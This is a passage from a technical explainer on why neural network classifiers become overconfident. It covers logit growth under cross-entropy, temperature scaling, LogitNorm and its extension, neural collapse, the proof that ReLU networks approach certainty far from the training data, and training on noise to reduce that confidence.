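Here $\hat{w}$ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1. Its boundary has the largest possible margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows no faster than $\log \log t$, and for almost all datasets it stays bounded. In the one-weight case, $\hat{w}$ is 1, which gives the $\log t$ found above.

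The proof starts from a vector that separates the data. Moving the weights along this vector raises every example's score and so lowers every term in the loss. The gradient is therefore never zero, so gradient descent cannot converge to finite weights. Each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its score, so as the weights grow, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples with the lowest scores. These examples lie closest to the boundary, and they determine the direction in which the weights grow.

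The training loss falls like $1/t$, but the direction of the weights converges much more slowly, at a rate of $1/\log t$. Accuracy can therefore improve long after the training loss looks negligible. If the limiting boundary misclassifies even one new example, the loss on new data grows like $\log t$. Soudry and colleagues proved a matching growth result for cross-entropy with more than two classes.

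They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with no weight decay, and kept going long after it had fitted the training images.

| Passes through the data | Norm of last-layer weights | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.9% |
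| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The norm rose by about 2.2 on average for each doubling of training time, consistent with roughly logarithmic growth. The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by over a quarter.

The theorem does not strictly cover this network, because all the layers change together in ordinary training. It applies to the last layer of a deep network if the features below stop changing, or to a single layer if the others stay fixed and the hidden units stop switching on and off. The popular Adam method also leads the weights in a different direction from plain gradient descent. But with any optimiser, scaling up the last layer of a network that classifies all its training data correctly lowers the loss further, so the loss has no minimum at finite weights.

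### Overconfidence on familiar data

In the same year, Guo and colleagues reported that the probabilities of modern networks had become less reliable even as their accuracy improved. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer residual network was more accurate, but its average confidence far exceeded its accuracy.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2017) looked for causes by changing one aspect of a CIFAR-100 network at a time. Calibration error rose with more layers or wider layers. It also rose with batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, although accuracy improved slightly. More weight decay reduced calibration error, even well past the amount that gave the best accuracy.

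Guo and colleagues said they could not claim causality, but they offered the same explanation as above, that once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. The results on size and weight decay fit this explanation well, because a larger network fits its training data more easily and weight decay directly opposes growth. The effect of batch normalisation is harder to account for, and they did not explain it.

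"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2017) also tracks a 110-layer network during training on CIFAR-100. When the learning rate was cut at the 250th epoch, test loss and test error dropped immediately. Test loss then rose for the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. The paper concludes that the network was gaining accuracy in a way that made its probabilities less reliable.

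If the main problem is that all the logits are too large, dividing them by one number should fix most of it. This method is called temperature scaling, and the number, called the temperature, is chosen to minimise cross-entropy on validation data. Guo and colleagues compared it with five other methods on image and text classifiers. Most of the other methods had many more parameters.

| Data and network | Calibration error before | After temperature scaling |
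|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer residual network | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer residual network | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet, 152-layer residual network | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| House numbers, 152-layer residual network | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Newsgroup posts, averaging network | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Reuters stories, averaging network | 0.9% | 0.9% |

A version with a separate factor for each class did no better on most datasets, and the factors it learned were nearly equal. This is good evidence that miscalibration on familiar inputs comes largely from the overall scale of the logits, as we would expect if logits grow during training.

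Why the logits grow too large is less settled. Mattei and Loureiro point to theoretical work on logistic regression in which calibration does not steadily worsen as parameters are added, so overfitting may be only part of the explanation. They also note that temperature scaling can make overconfidence worse. If the classifier happens to make no mistakes on a small validation set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which pushes confidence to one on every input. Their simplest remedy is to allow only temperatures of 1 or more.

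The temperature is also fitted only on familiar inputs. It lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs too, but by an amount chosen without any unfamiliar data.

### Removing the incentive to grow

In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) linked logit growth during training to the detection of unfamiliar inputs. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and recorded the average logit norm during training for CIFAR-10 images and for photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The norm rose for both, although the network never trained on house numbers. With ordinary cross-entropy, the average norm was 12.80 for CIFAR-10 and 10.91 for SVHN.

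The direction of the logit vector $z$ alone decides the predicted class, but cross-entropy also depends on its length, $\|z\|$. Their method, LogitNorm, divides the logits by their own length before computing the loss:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y / (\tau \|z\|)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / (\tau \|z\|)}}$$

The rescaled vector always has length $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a constant, so doubling the original logits no longer changes the loss. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the logit vector and turns it without directly lengthening it.

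Fixing the length also puts a floor under the loss. No entry of the rescaled vector can be above $1/\tau$ or below $-1/\tau$. Even if the correct class had the highest possible value and the other $K - 1$ classes the lowest, the loss would be

$$\log\left(1 + (K-1)e^{-2/\tau}\right)$$

For ten classes and $\tau = 1$, this floor is 0.797. The true minimum is higher, because a vector of length 1 cannot have every entry at 1 or −1. The best vector of length 1 gives the correct class a probability of only 0.24 and a loss of 1.42. Wei and colleagues found that such a high floor makes training difficult, and used $\tau = 0.04$ for CIFAR-10, which lowers the floor almost to zero.

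With that setting, the loss uses logits rescaled to length 25, about twice the average norm under ordinary cross-entropy, so the network does not have to fit its training labels with small logits. LogitNorm reduces confidence because lengthening the original logits no longer lowers the loss, and the baseline computes confidence from those original logits.

They tested the baseline on six sets of unfamiliar images, averaging over five training runs. FPR95 here is the share of unfamiliar images accepted.

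| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | FPR95, cross-entropy | FPR95, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 50.3% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 64.1% | 28.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of six sets | 49.5% | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 79.1% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places | 81.1% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of six sets | 79.8% | 58.5% |

LogitNorm barely changed accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 was 94.7% with it and 94.8% without. The gains in detecting unfamiliar inputs varied widely, and a CIFAR-100 network hardly improved when tested on photographs of places.

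LogitNorm produced probabilities that were far too low on familiar images. The CIFAR-10 network trained with it had a calibration error of 67%, compared with 3.2% under cross-entropy. Since it was right about 95% of the time, its average confidence must have been around 28%. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.4%, slightly below the 0.7% for cross-entropy after the same correction. Even before that correction, when the network was severely underconfident, it detected unfamiliar inputs much better than the overconfident network trained with cross-entropy.

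### Why growth alone does not spoil detection

Wei and colleagues argue that growing logits cause overconfidence, which makes familiar and unfamiliar inputs hard to separate. The first half of the argument is sound, but the second does not follow from it. With two classes, confidence depends only on the size $d$ of the gap between the logits:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive factor multiplies every gap by that factor, so the inputs stay in the same order. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order, so neither changes. In the one-weight example, the training point has higher confidence than the unfamiliar point at every moment after the start. A threshold between the two confidences separates the points perfectly at both $t = 10$ and $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, but it must rise from a value above 0.66 to one above 0.98.

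With more than two classes, multiplying all the logits by a common factor can change how inputs rank by maximum softmax probability. When the factor is very large, the second-ranked class holds nearly all the remaining probability, so the ranking depends on the gap between the two largest logits. When the factor is very small, the ranking depends on how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit. Liang and colleagues' detector approaches this limit with a temperature of 1,000. But the fitted temperatures in Zhang and colleagues' tests added at most 2.3 points of AUROC, whereas LogitNorm added an average of 5.4 points for CIFAR-10 and 10.6 for CIFAR-100. This suggests that LogitNorm does more than shrink the logits, though the comparison is loose because fitted temperatures usually rescale them less than LogitNorm does.

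A comparison in the LogitNorm paper supports this. Wei and colleagues also trained a network with ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty proportional to the logit norm. The norms in the table are averages for CIFAR-10 and house-number images, while the detection results are averages over all six unfamiliar sets.

| Training loss | Norm, familiar | Norm, unfamiliar | Ratio | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
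| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.17 | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Cross-entropy with penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.09 | 73.3% | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.02 | 96.9% | 15.7% |

The penalty made the logits almost as small as LogitNorm did, and detection got much worse. If LogitNorm had only shrunk the cross-entropy logits until the familiar norm was 1.48, the unfamiliar norm would have been about 1.26, but it was 0.49. The network must have learned features or weights that respond much more weakly to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

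It isn't clear why removing the incentive for logits to grow improves detection of unfamiliar images. One possibility is that, under cross-entropy, anything that lengthens the logit vectors of training images lowers the loss, including features that unfamiliar images share. Under LogitNorm, such features help only if they improve the vectors' direction. Wei and colleagues did not test this, and left a theory of the improvement to future work.

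*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) helps explain why a penalty behaves differently. It analyses linear classifiers whose loss mixes cross-entropy with a convex penalty on the logits, such as their square. The penalty gives each training example's loss a minimum at a finite logit. In the one-weight example, with 90% of the weight on cross-entropy and 10% on the squared logit, $w$ stops at about 1.11 instead of growing forever. Confidence is then 0.75 on the training point and 0.58 on the unfamiliar one.

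With many training examples, a linear classifier cannot put every logit exactly at the target, so training clusters the logits as tightly around the target as possible. For Gaussian data, Beck and colleagues prove that this changes the direction of the weights as well as their length. Training now makes the spread of the logits small relative to their average, rather than maximizing the margin. Using a penalty is therefore not equivalent to training normally and then raising the temperature. However, the clustering applies to inputs like those in training, and the penalty does not push the logits of unfamiliar inputs below the target. This is consistent with the nearly equal norms in the table, though a linear theory cannot establish what happened in a deep network.

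### Extended LogitNorm

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found two kinds of collapse in the feature vectors of networks trained with LogitNorm. In dimensional collapse, the features of CIFAR-10 images varied mostly along a few directions. In origin collapse, the feature vectors of unfamiliar images were close to zero. When they trained a network with only two features so that they could plot each image as a point, unfamiliar images of house numbers gathered near the origin. This already happens to some extent under cross-entropy, and they argue that LogitNorm encourages it.

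Their argument is that dividing by the logit norm is nearly the same as dividing by the feature norm. For features $h$, final-layer weights $W$ and offsets $b$, they give the bounds

$$\sigma_{\min}\|h\| - \|b\| \;\le\; \|z\| \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}\|h\| + \|b\|$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest factors by which $W$ stretches a vector. The lower bound needs a qualification. A network with 512 features and ten classes has at least 502 directions in which the features can change without affecting any logit, and in those directions the stretch is zero. But when they measured the two norms in networks trained on four datasets, they found them to be roughly proportional.

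Origin collapse, though described as a fault, suits the maximum softmax probability baseline, because unfamiliar inputs with short feature vectors get small logits and therefore low confidence. However, LogitNorm worked badly with some other detectors that use the features, and it lowered accuracy. After 200 passes through CIFAR-100, accuracy was 76.1% with LogitNorm and 77.5% with cross-entropy, a larger drop than Wei and colleagues had found.

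The proposed repair replaces the distance from the origin with the distance from the decision boundaries, the surfaces on which two classes have equal logits. If $m$ is the predicted class, the average distance to its boundaries with the other classes is

$$D(h) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k \neq m} \frac{z_m - z_k}{\|w_m - w_k\|}$$

Extended LogitNorm divides the logits by $D(h)$ before computing the cross-entropy, where $D(h)$ is the average distance from the feature vector $h$ to the boundaries between the predicted class and the other classes. In the toy network from the first section, with logits of (4, 1, 0), those distances are 2.00 and 1.79. Their average is 1.89, so the rescaled logits are about (2.11, 0.53, 0).

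Doubling the features in this network doubles both the logits and the distances to the boundaries, so the loss stays the same. Doubling the final-layer weights doubles the logits but not the distances, so the rescaled logits double. Extended LogitNorm therefore removes the benefit of longer feature vectors but still allows the loss to fall as the final-layer weights grow. The weights can set the scale of the logits, which may be why the method needs no constant like $\tau$.

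The distance $D(h)$ is zero wherever all the boundaries of the predicted class meet. With 512 features and ten classes, these points form a 503-dimensional space, whereas the feature norm is zero only at the origin. Ding and colleagues argue that this larger space keeps training from drawing features towards one point. In their measurements, the variation in the features was spread over more directions than under LogitNorm.

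They compared the three losses on near and far images, using the maximum softmax probability baseline as the detector. ImageNet-200 is a version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, LogitNorm | AUROC, Extended LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
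| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3% | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Near | 76.0% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Far | 85.2% | 91.5% | 93.2% |

Both methods help consistently on far images. On near images, LogitNorm does worse than cross-entropy on every dataset except CIFAR-10, and the extended version roughly matches cross-entropy. Wei and colleagues tested mostly on textures, scenes and house numbers, so their averages are weak evidence about unseen classes that look like the training classes. An image from such a class probably activates many of the same features as a familiar image, so either method would have little difference in norm to enlarge.

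### Neural collapse and lost directions

When a network keeps training long after it has fitted its data, it tends towards an arrangement called neural collapse. The feature vectors of each class converge towards a single point, and these points spread out symmetrically, as far from one another as possible. The final-layer weights line up with the points. With $K$ classes, the remaining variation lies in $K - 1$ dimensions.

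Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) found in *Unpacking Softmax* that starting with small logits can compress a network even further. They trained networks with a high softmax temperature, which at first gives all classes almost equal probabilities for every example, so the network can lower its loss only by growing its logits. The logits grew much faster than in ordinary training, mainly because successive layers came to amplify the same few directions. For a 50-layer residual network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the number of independent directions in the logits fell from 99 to 27.

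This compression helped one detector, NECO, whose design assumes the geometry of neural collapse. Its AUROC rose from 77.8% to 87.5% with a network trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. But the compression also made the features less useful for other tasks. The researchers trained linear classifiers on each layer's features to label images from another dataset. In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, the last layer's accuracy was 19% below the best layer's after ordinary training and 50% below it after training at a high temperature.

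In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) took a less favourable view of collapse after studying networks trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures. All the classes in a set of tissue slides share the look of a microscope image, which does not help to tell them apart, so cross-entropy does not train the network to represent it. If a network trained on tissue slides is then given a satellite picture, the obvious differences may lie in directions that the network has suppressed. In six of their eight datasets, the features varied along roughly as many directions as there were classes.

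A proven bound limits how far the distributions of softmax confidence can differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The difference must be small if both kinds of input look alike within the class directions, have little activity outside them, and pass through a final layer that mostly ignores the other directions. Rescaling the logits cannot help in that case, because the final layer never receives the information that would separate the inputs.

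To restore the missing directions, they used a second network, DINOv2, which had been trained on a wide variety of images without labels. During training, the classifier also had to predict the part of DINOv2's features that did not distinguish the classes. On images from other domains, this raised the baseline's average AUROC from 81.0% to 84.3%. A detector that measures distances between feature vectors improved from 91.2% to 95.6%, halving its gap to a perfect score. The baseline probably gained less because it uses the features only through a final layer trained to separate the classes.

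The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different training data and detectors. Compressing familiar images into a few directions can make unfamiliar ones stand out, but only if the network still responds to whatever makes them different. Keeping that information is not enough on its own. The distance-based detector, using DINOv2's own features, detected images from other domains with an AUROC of 99.6%. On unseen classes from the same domain, such as a new type of tissue, its AUROC was 62.3%, below the baseline's 73.0% with an ordinary classifier.

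## Why confidence rises far from the data, 2018 to 2019

Weight decay limits how large logits grow during training, but it doesn't stop them growing with distance. In the one-weight classifier from the previous section, weight decay held the weight at 5.83, but the classifier would still give an input of 3 a confidence above 0.9999999.

In 2019, Hein and colleagues presented a proof that the same thing happens in deep ReLU networks, under a mild condition. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence as close to 1 as desired. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected this in 2014 because deep networks seemed roughly linear. The proof needs only the fact that a ReLU network is exactly piecewise linear.

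### A network made of linear pieces

A ReLU unit passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so at any moment it is either on or off. Once we know which units are on, every layer just computes weighted sums and adds offsets, and a stack of such layers does the same. For all inputs that switch on the same units, the logits are therefore

$$z(x) = Vx + c$$

where the matrix $V$ has one row of weights for each class and $c$ has one offset for each class. Convolutions, residual connections and average or max pooling fit this description too.

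Inputs that switch on the same units form a region. For a fixed on-off pattern, each unit's condition is a linear inequality in $x$, so the region is an intersection of half-spaces. The region is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ on-off patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

A toy network with one input $x$ and two hidden units, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, x-4)$, has three regions. Suppose the logit for class 1 is 0.5 times the second unit, and the logit for class 2 is 0.1 times the first.

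| Input | Logit for class 1 | Logit for class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 4 | 0 | $0.1x$ |
| Above 4 | $0.5x - 2$ | $0.1x$ |

### Following a ray outwards

As a number $a$ grows, the points $ax$ move along the ray from the origin through an input $x$. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so the ray can't return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.

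In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is

$$z_k(ax) - z_j(ax) = a\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (c_k - c_j)$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. The offsets stay fixed while the first term grows in proportion to $a$. Let $k$ be the class with the largest value of $v_k \cdot x$. However unfavourable its offset, its logit eventually exceeds all the others, and every gap then grows without limit. The probability of class $k$ is

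$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-(z_k - z_j)}}$$

Each term in the sum shrinks towards zero, so the probability tends to 1.

In the toy network, the ray from $x = 1$ enters its last region at $a = 4$, and from there the gap in favour of class 1 is $0.4a - 2$. At $a = 4$ the gap is −0.4, so the network predicts class 2 with confidence 0.60. Confidence falls to 0.50 at $a = 5$, where the prediction switches to class 1, then rises to 0.62 at $a = 6.25$, 0.88 at $a = 10$ and 0.9997 at $a = 25$. The theorem covers only the limit as $a$ grows, so confidence can fall along the way.

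The theorem also does not establish whether the final prediction is correct, because the predicted class depends on the weights in the last region, which may contain no training images.

### Directions that escape

The theorem requires that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. If two classes have identical rows, the difference between their logits stays constant along the ray. If those logits are also the largest, the probability remains split between the two classes and confidence does not approach 1.

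The toy network does not meet this condition for negative inputs. Both hidden units are off, so both rows are zero and confidence stays at 0.50 however far the input moves. Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine identical rows in a normally trained network unless its output was constant. Such rows could rule out high confidence in every direction only if they occurred in every region that extends to infinity, and Hein and colleagues knew of no way to train such a network.

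The qualifier "almost any" input is needed because two different rows can still have equal products with $x$. For example, if $v_1 - v_2 = (1, -1)$, its product with the input (1, 1) is zero, so the gap between the classes stays constant along the ray through that input. The ray runs parallel to the boundary between the two classes and never gets further from it. For each pair of classes, the exceptional inputs lie on a plane through the origin, or its equivalent in higher dimensions. Because there are finitely many pairs and regions, the exceptions have zero volume, and an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero chance of being one.

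### Why a temperature does not help

Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature $T$ divides the gap by $T$, but the gap still grows without limit. The table shows the effect on the toy network.

| Multiplier $a$ | Gap | Confidence | Confidence at temperature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 25 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.88 |
| 85 | 32 | over 0.9999 | 0.9997 |

A confidence of 99.9% requires a gap of about 6.9 after division by the temperature. The toy network reaches that confidence at $a = 22$ without temperature scaling, at $a = 74$ with a temperature of 4, and at about $a = 17{,}300$ with the temperature of 1,000 that Liang and colleagues used.

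With two classes, the temperature doesn't even delay the problem for detection. Suppose a familiar input has a gap of 5. Every point on the ray beyond $a = 17.5$ has a larger gap, so it gets higher confidence than the familiar input at any temperature.

Hein and colleagues concluded that no technique that uses only the classifier's output can identify these inputs. This is true of a threshold on confidence, but the claim is too strong if the output includes the logits. Familiar inputs have logits of limited size, while the gaps between logits grow without limit along the ray, so a detector that also rejected unusually large gaps would eventually flag the scaled input.

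### Scaling noise until the network is certain

The proof shows that a large enough multiplier exists for almost every input, but not how large it must be. To find out, Hein and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and residual networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all with weight decay. They then took images of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest multiplier, starting from 1, that raised confidence to 99.9%. The medians below come from 10,000 trials.

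| Trained on | Test error | Median multiplier for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 3.53% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The search always succeeded, and for MNIST it usually needed only a small multiplier. Hein and colleagues didn't explain why the SVHN network needed one nearly 19 times as large. The multiplier has no obvious relation to accuracy, since the two most accurate networks had the smallest and largest multipliers.

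Most of the scaled images had pixel values above the maximum of 1, so they were not valid. For the last column, Hein and colleagues clipped them, setting every value above 1 to 1. At least 98.7% of the clipped images still got more than 95% confidence.

The theorem does not explain this result, because clipping moves an image off its ray. With uniform noise and a multiplier of 8.1, about 88% of the values exceed 1 before clipping. Clipping these values to 1 leaves a mostly white image with coloured specks. The networks evidently assign such images high confidence, but this finding is specific to these networks and could have been different.

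Much smaller changes to an input can also produce confident mistakes. Hein and colleagues started from smoothed noise images, on which average confidence ranged from 0.463 for the MNIST network to 0.825 for the CIFAR-10 network. They searched for changes of at most 0.3 per pixel that would raise confidence as much as possible. The average reached 1.000 for all four networks, and the altered images still looked like noise. Because the search aimed for high confidence, this average doesn't indicate how often a network would be so confident on unaltered noise.

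### Photographs from other datasets

Pixel values have an upper limit, so an image can move only a short way along its ray before it stops being valid. If the limit is 1 and the image's brightest value is 0.8, the largest permitted multiplier is 1.25. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not apply directly to images. A photograph from another dataset also has different content from a training photograph and pixel values in the same range, so it is not a multiple of one.

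The same ordinarily trained networks gave lower confidence to other datasets than to their own test images.

| Trained on | Average confidence on own test images | Average confidence on other datasets | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.492 to 0.821 | 88.3% to 99.6% |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.722 to 0.732 | 93.5% to 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.738 to 0.800 | 85.0% to 87.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.531 to 0.592 | 69.0% to 74.4% |

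The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was lowest on photographs of classrooms and highest on house numbers. The MNIST network's average confidence was highest on handwritten letters, some of which, such as "o" and "i", can look exactly like digits.

These confidences are too high as probabilities, but they are lower than those on familiar images. A scaled input, by contrast, eventually gets higher confidence than almost any familiar image. The theorem therefore cannot explain the baseline's mistakes on ordinary photographs, which were still common. A threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepted 67% to 78% of the images from each of the other datasets.

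Part of the disagreement over this theorem comes from different uses of the word "far". Hein and colleagues use it for inputs at a great distance from the training data, while *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) uses it for unfamiliar images whose pixel values stay within the usual range.

### Inputs with no upper limit

The theorem applies more directly to measurements that have no fixed maximum. The proof still works when only one measurement grows and the rest of the input stays the same, as often happens. An input that starts at a point $p$ and moves a distance $a$ in the direction $d$ eventually stays in one region, where the gap is $a(v_k - v_j)\cdot d$ plus a constant.

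Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a version in which only one feature grows. They were concerned with medical records, where a shift in a hospital's patients or procedures can make a model less reliable. Confidence tends to 1 as the feature grows if, in the last region the input enters, every class gives that feature a nonzero weight and no two classes give it the same weight.

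Ulmer and Cinà also asked whether combining several networks would help. An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task, and their disagreement serves as a sign of uncertainty. They proved that three common measures of this uncertainty approach fixed values as the feature grows, because each network's probabilities stop changing. For instance, if three of five networks give class A a probability approaching 1 and the other two do the same for class B, the average probability of A approaches 0.6.

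They concluded that such methods cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. For an ensemble, this does not follow from the theorem alone. An average confidence of 0.6 on an unfamiliar input would still stand out if the ensemble gave familiar inputs 0.99. The proof rules out uncertainty that keeps rising with distance, but the level where it settles could be high or low, depending on how much the networks disagree.

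Time is an input that does keep growing. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) studied networks that take a brain scan and its date and predict one of three stages of disease. They extended the theorem to the case where the scan stays fixed while the date grows. The scan's contribution to each first-layer unit is then constant and acts as part of the unit's offset, which leaves a smaller network whose only input is the date. Strictly, the rows of $V$ must differ in their weights on the date, because the gap would stay constant if they differed only in their weights on the scan.

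A network that used only the current scan and date was trained on scans from 2005 to 2008. Its calibration error was 0.10 on new scans from that period, 0.52 on scans from 2016 to 2022, and 0.55 on scans from 2023 to 2025, though the last group had only 11 scans. Its predictions also got much worse: a score that averages performance over the three stages fell from 49% to about 6%. Worse predictions would raise calibration error even if confidence had not changed, so the real data don't isolate the effect in the theorem.

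Hoffmann and Klein also simulated a disease with ten stages. This time their network also used each patient's earlier records. It was right 78% of the time within the training period and 14% of the time outside it, where its calibration error was 0.64. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the calibration error, so the network's average confidence outside the training period was at most about 0.78. That is far too high for a model that is usually wrong, but it is far enough below 1 that many of these predictions had not reached the limit the theorem describes.

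### How soon, and in which networks

A large network can have very many regions, so the last one might in principle begin very far away. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that ReLU networks become nearly linear much sooner. They trained networks to fit curves, then fitted straight lines to their predictions along directions from the origin, outside the training range. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions.

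For very wide networks with one hidden layer, they also proved that at distance $t$ from the origin, the slope differs from its final value by at most a constant divided by $t$. Doubling the distance therefore halves this bound. Both results concern networks trained with squared error to predict a number, so they are only indirect evidence about image classifiers.

Linear growth is sometimes correct. Xu and colleagues proved that if the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction, these networks can learn it everywhere. A classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative should likewise become more certain as the numbers move away from zero. High confidence far from the data is a mistake only when the pattern in the training data does not continue there.

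Many newer networks replace ReLU with smooth functions such as GELU, which is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The proof does not cover GELU, because a GELU network is not exactly linear in any region. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small GELU networks to compute $x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3. One with 64 hidden units gave about 1,100 at $x = 200$ and 1,180 at $x = -200$. The correct answer for both is 40,000, so the outputs had grown roughly linearly.

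In a wider test of 15 networks, the outputs of 14 grew without limit for both very positive and very negative inputs. In the exception, every hidden unit had a positive input weight, so all of them switched off for very negative inputs and the output settled at a constant, as in the toy network. With sigmoid units, the output stayed bounded in both directions because the units level off.

Normalisation layers can also stop outputs from growing without limit. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the activations by ten leaves the result almost unchanged. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network keeps its expected output bounded after training. In their experiments on networks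 with two 128-unit layers, outputs grew linearly without layer normalisation but soon levelled off with it.

In transformers, residual connections add each block's input to its output, so a large signal can bypass the normalisation inside the blocks. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the bound holds when the output layer reads a vector that has just passed through a final normalisation.

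A bound on the logits stops confidence from tending to 1, but can still allow very high confidence. Plain layer normalisation gives a vector of 768 features a length of about 27.7. If the weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 0.5, the gap between their logits can be as large as 13.9, which gives a confidence of 0.999999 in a two-class model.

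## Networks designed to lose confidence with distance, 2018 to 2025

Far from the training data, the confidence of a classifier with $K$ classes should ideally fall to $1/K$, its value when every class is equally likely. This requires either that the logits become nearly equal there or that another part of the model evens out the probabilities. Limiting the size of the logits does not by itself make the classifier unsure.

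### Logits that fade

The logits do become equal in a radial basis function network, the one design that made no confident errors on noise in Goodfellow and colleagues' tests. Hein and colleagues proved this for a network that computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training example $x_l$:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly each bump fades. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example. No bump is then higher than $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, so the gap between any two logits is at most $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$, where $A$ is the largest value of $\sum_l |\alpha_{jl} - \alpha_{kl}|$ for any pair of classes. The gap shrinks to zero as $r$ grows. Every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once

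$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 20$, confidence is at most 0.11 beyond a distance of 2.31 and at most 0.101 beyond 2.76.

This guarantee holds whatever weights training produces. But radial basis networks generalise poorly, and Hein and colleagues described finding neural networks with a similar property as a very important open problem.

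### Training on noise

Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) trains an ordinary network on batches that are half noise. The loss includes an extra term, the logarithm of the network's confidence on that noise, which is lowest when the network gives all classes equal probability. To make the noise, the method shuffles the pixels of training images or draws pixel values at random, then blurs the result and stretches its contrast.

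A stronger version, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), searches for the change to each noise image, of at most 0.3 per pixel, that most raises the network's confidence. It then trains the network on the altered image. The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
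| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
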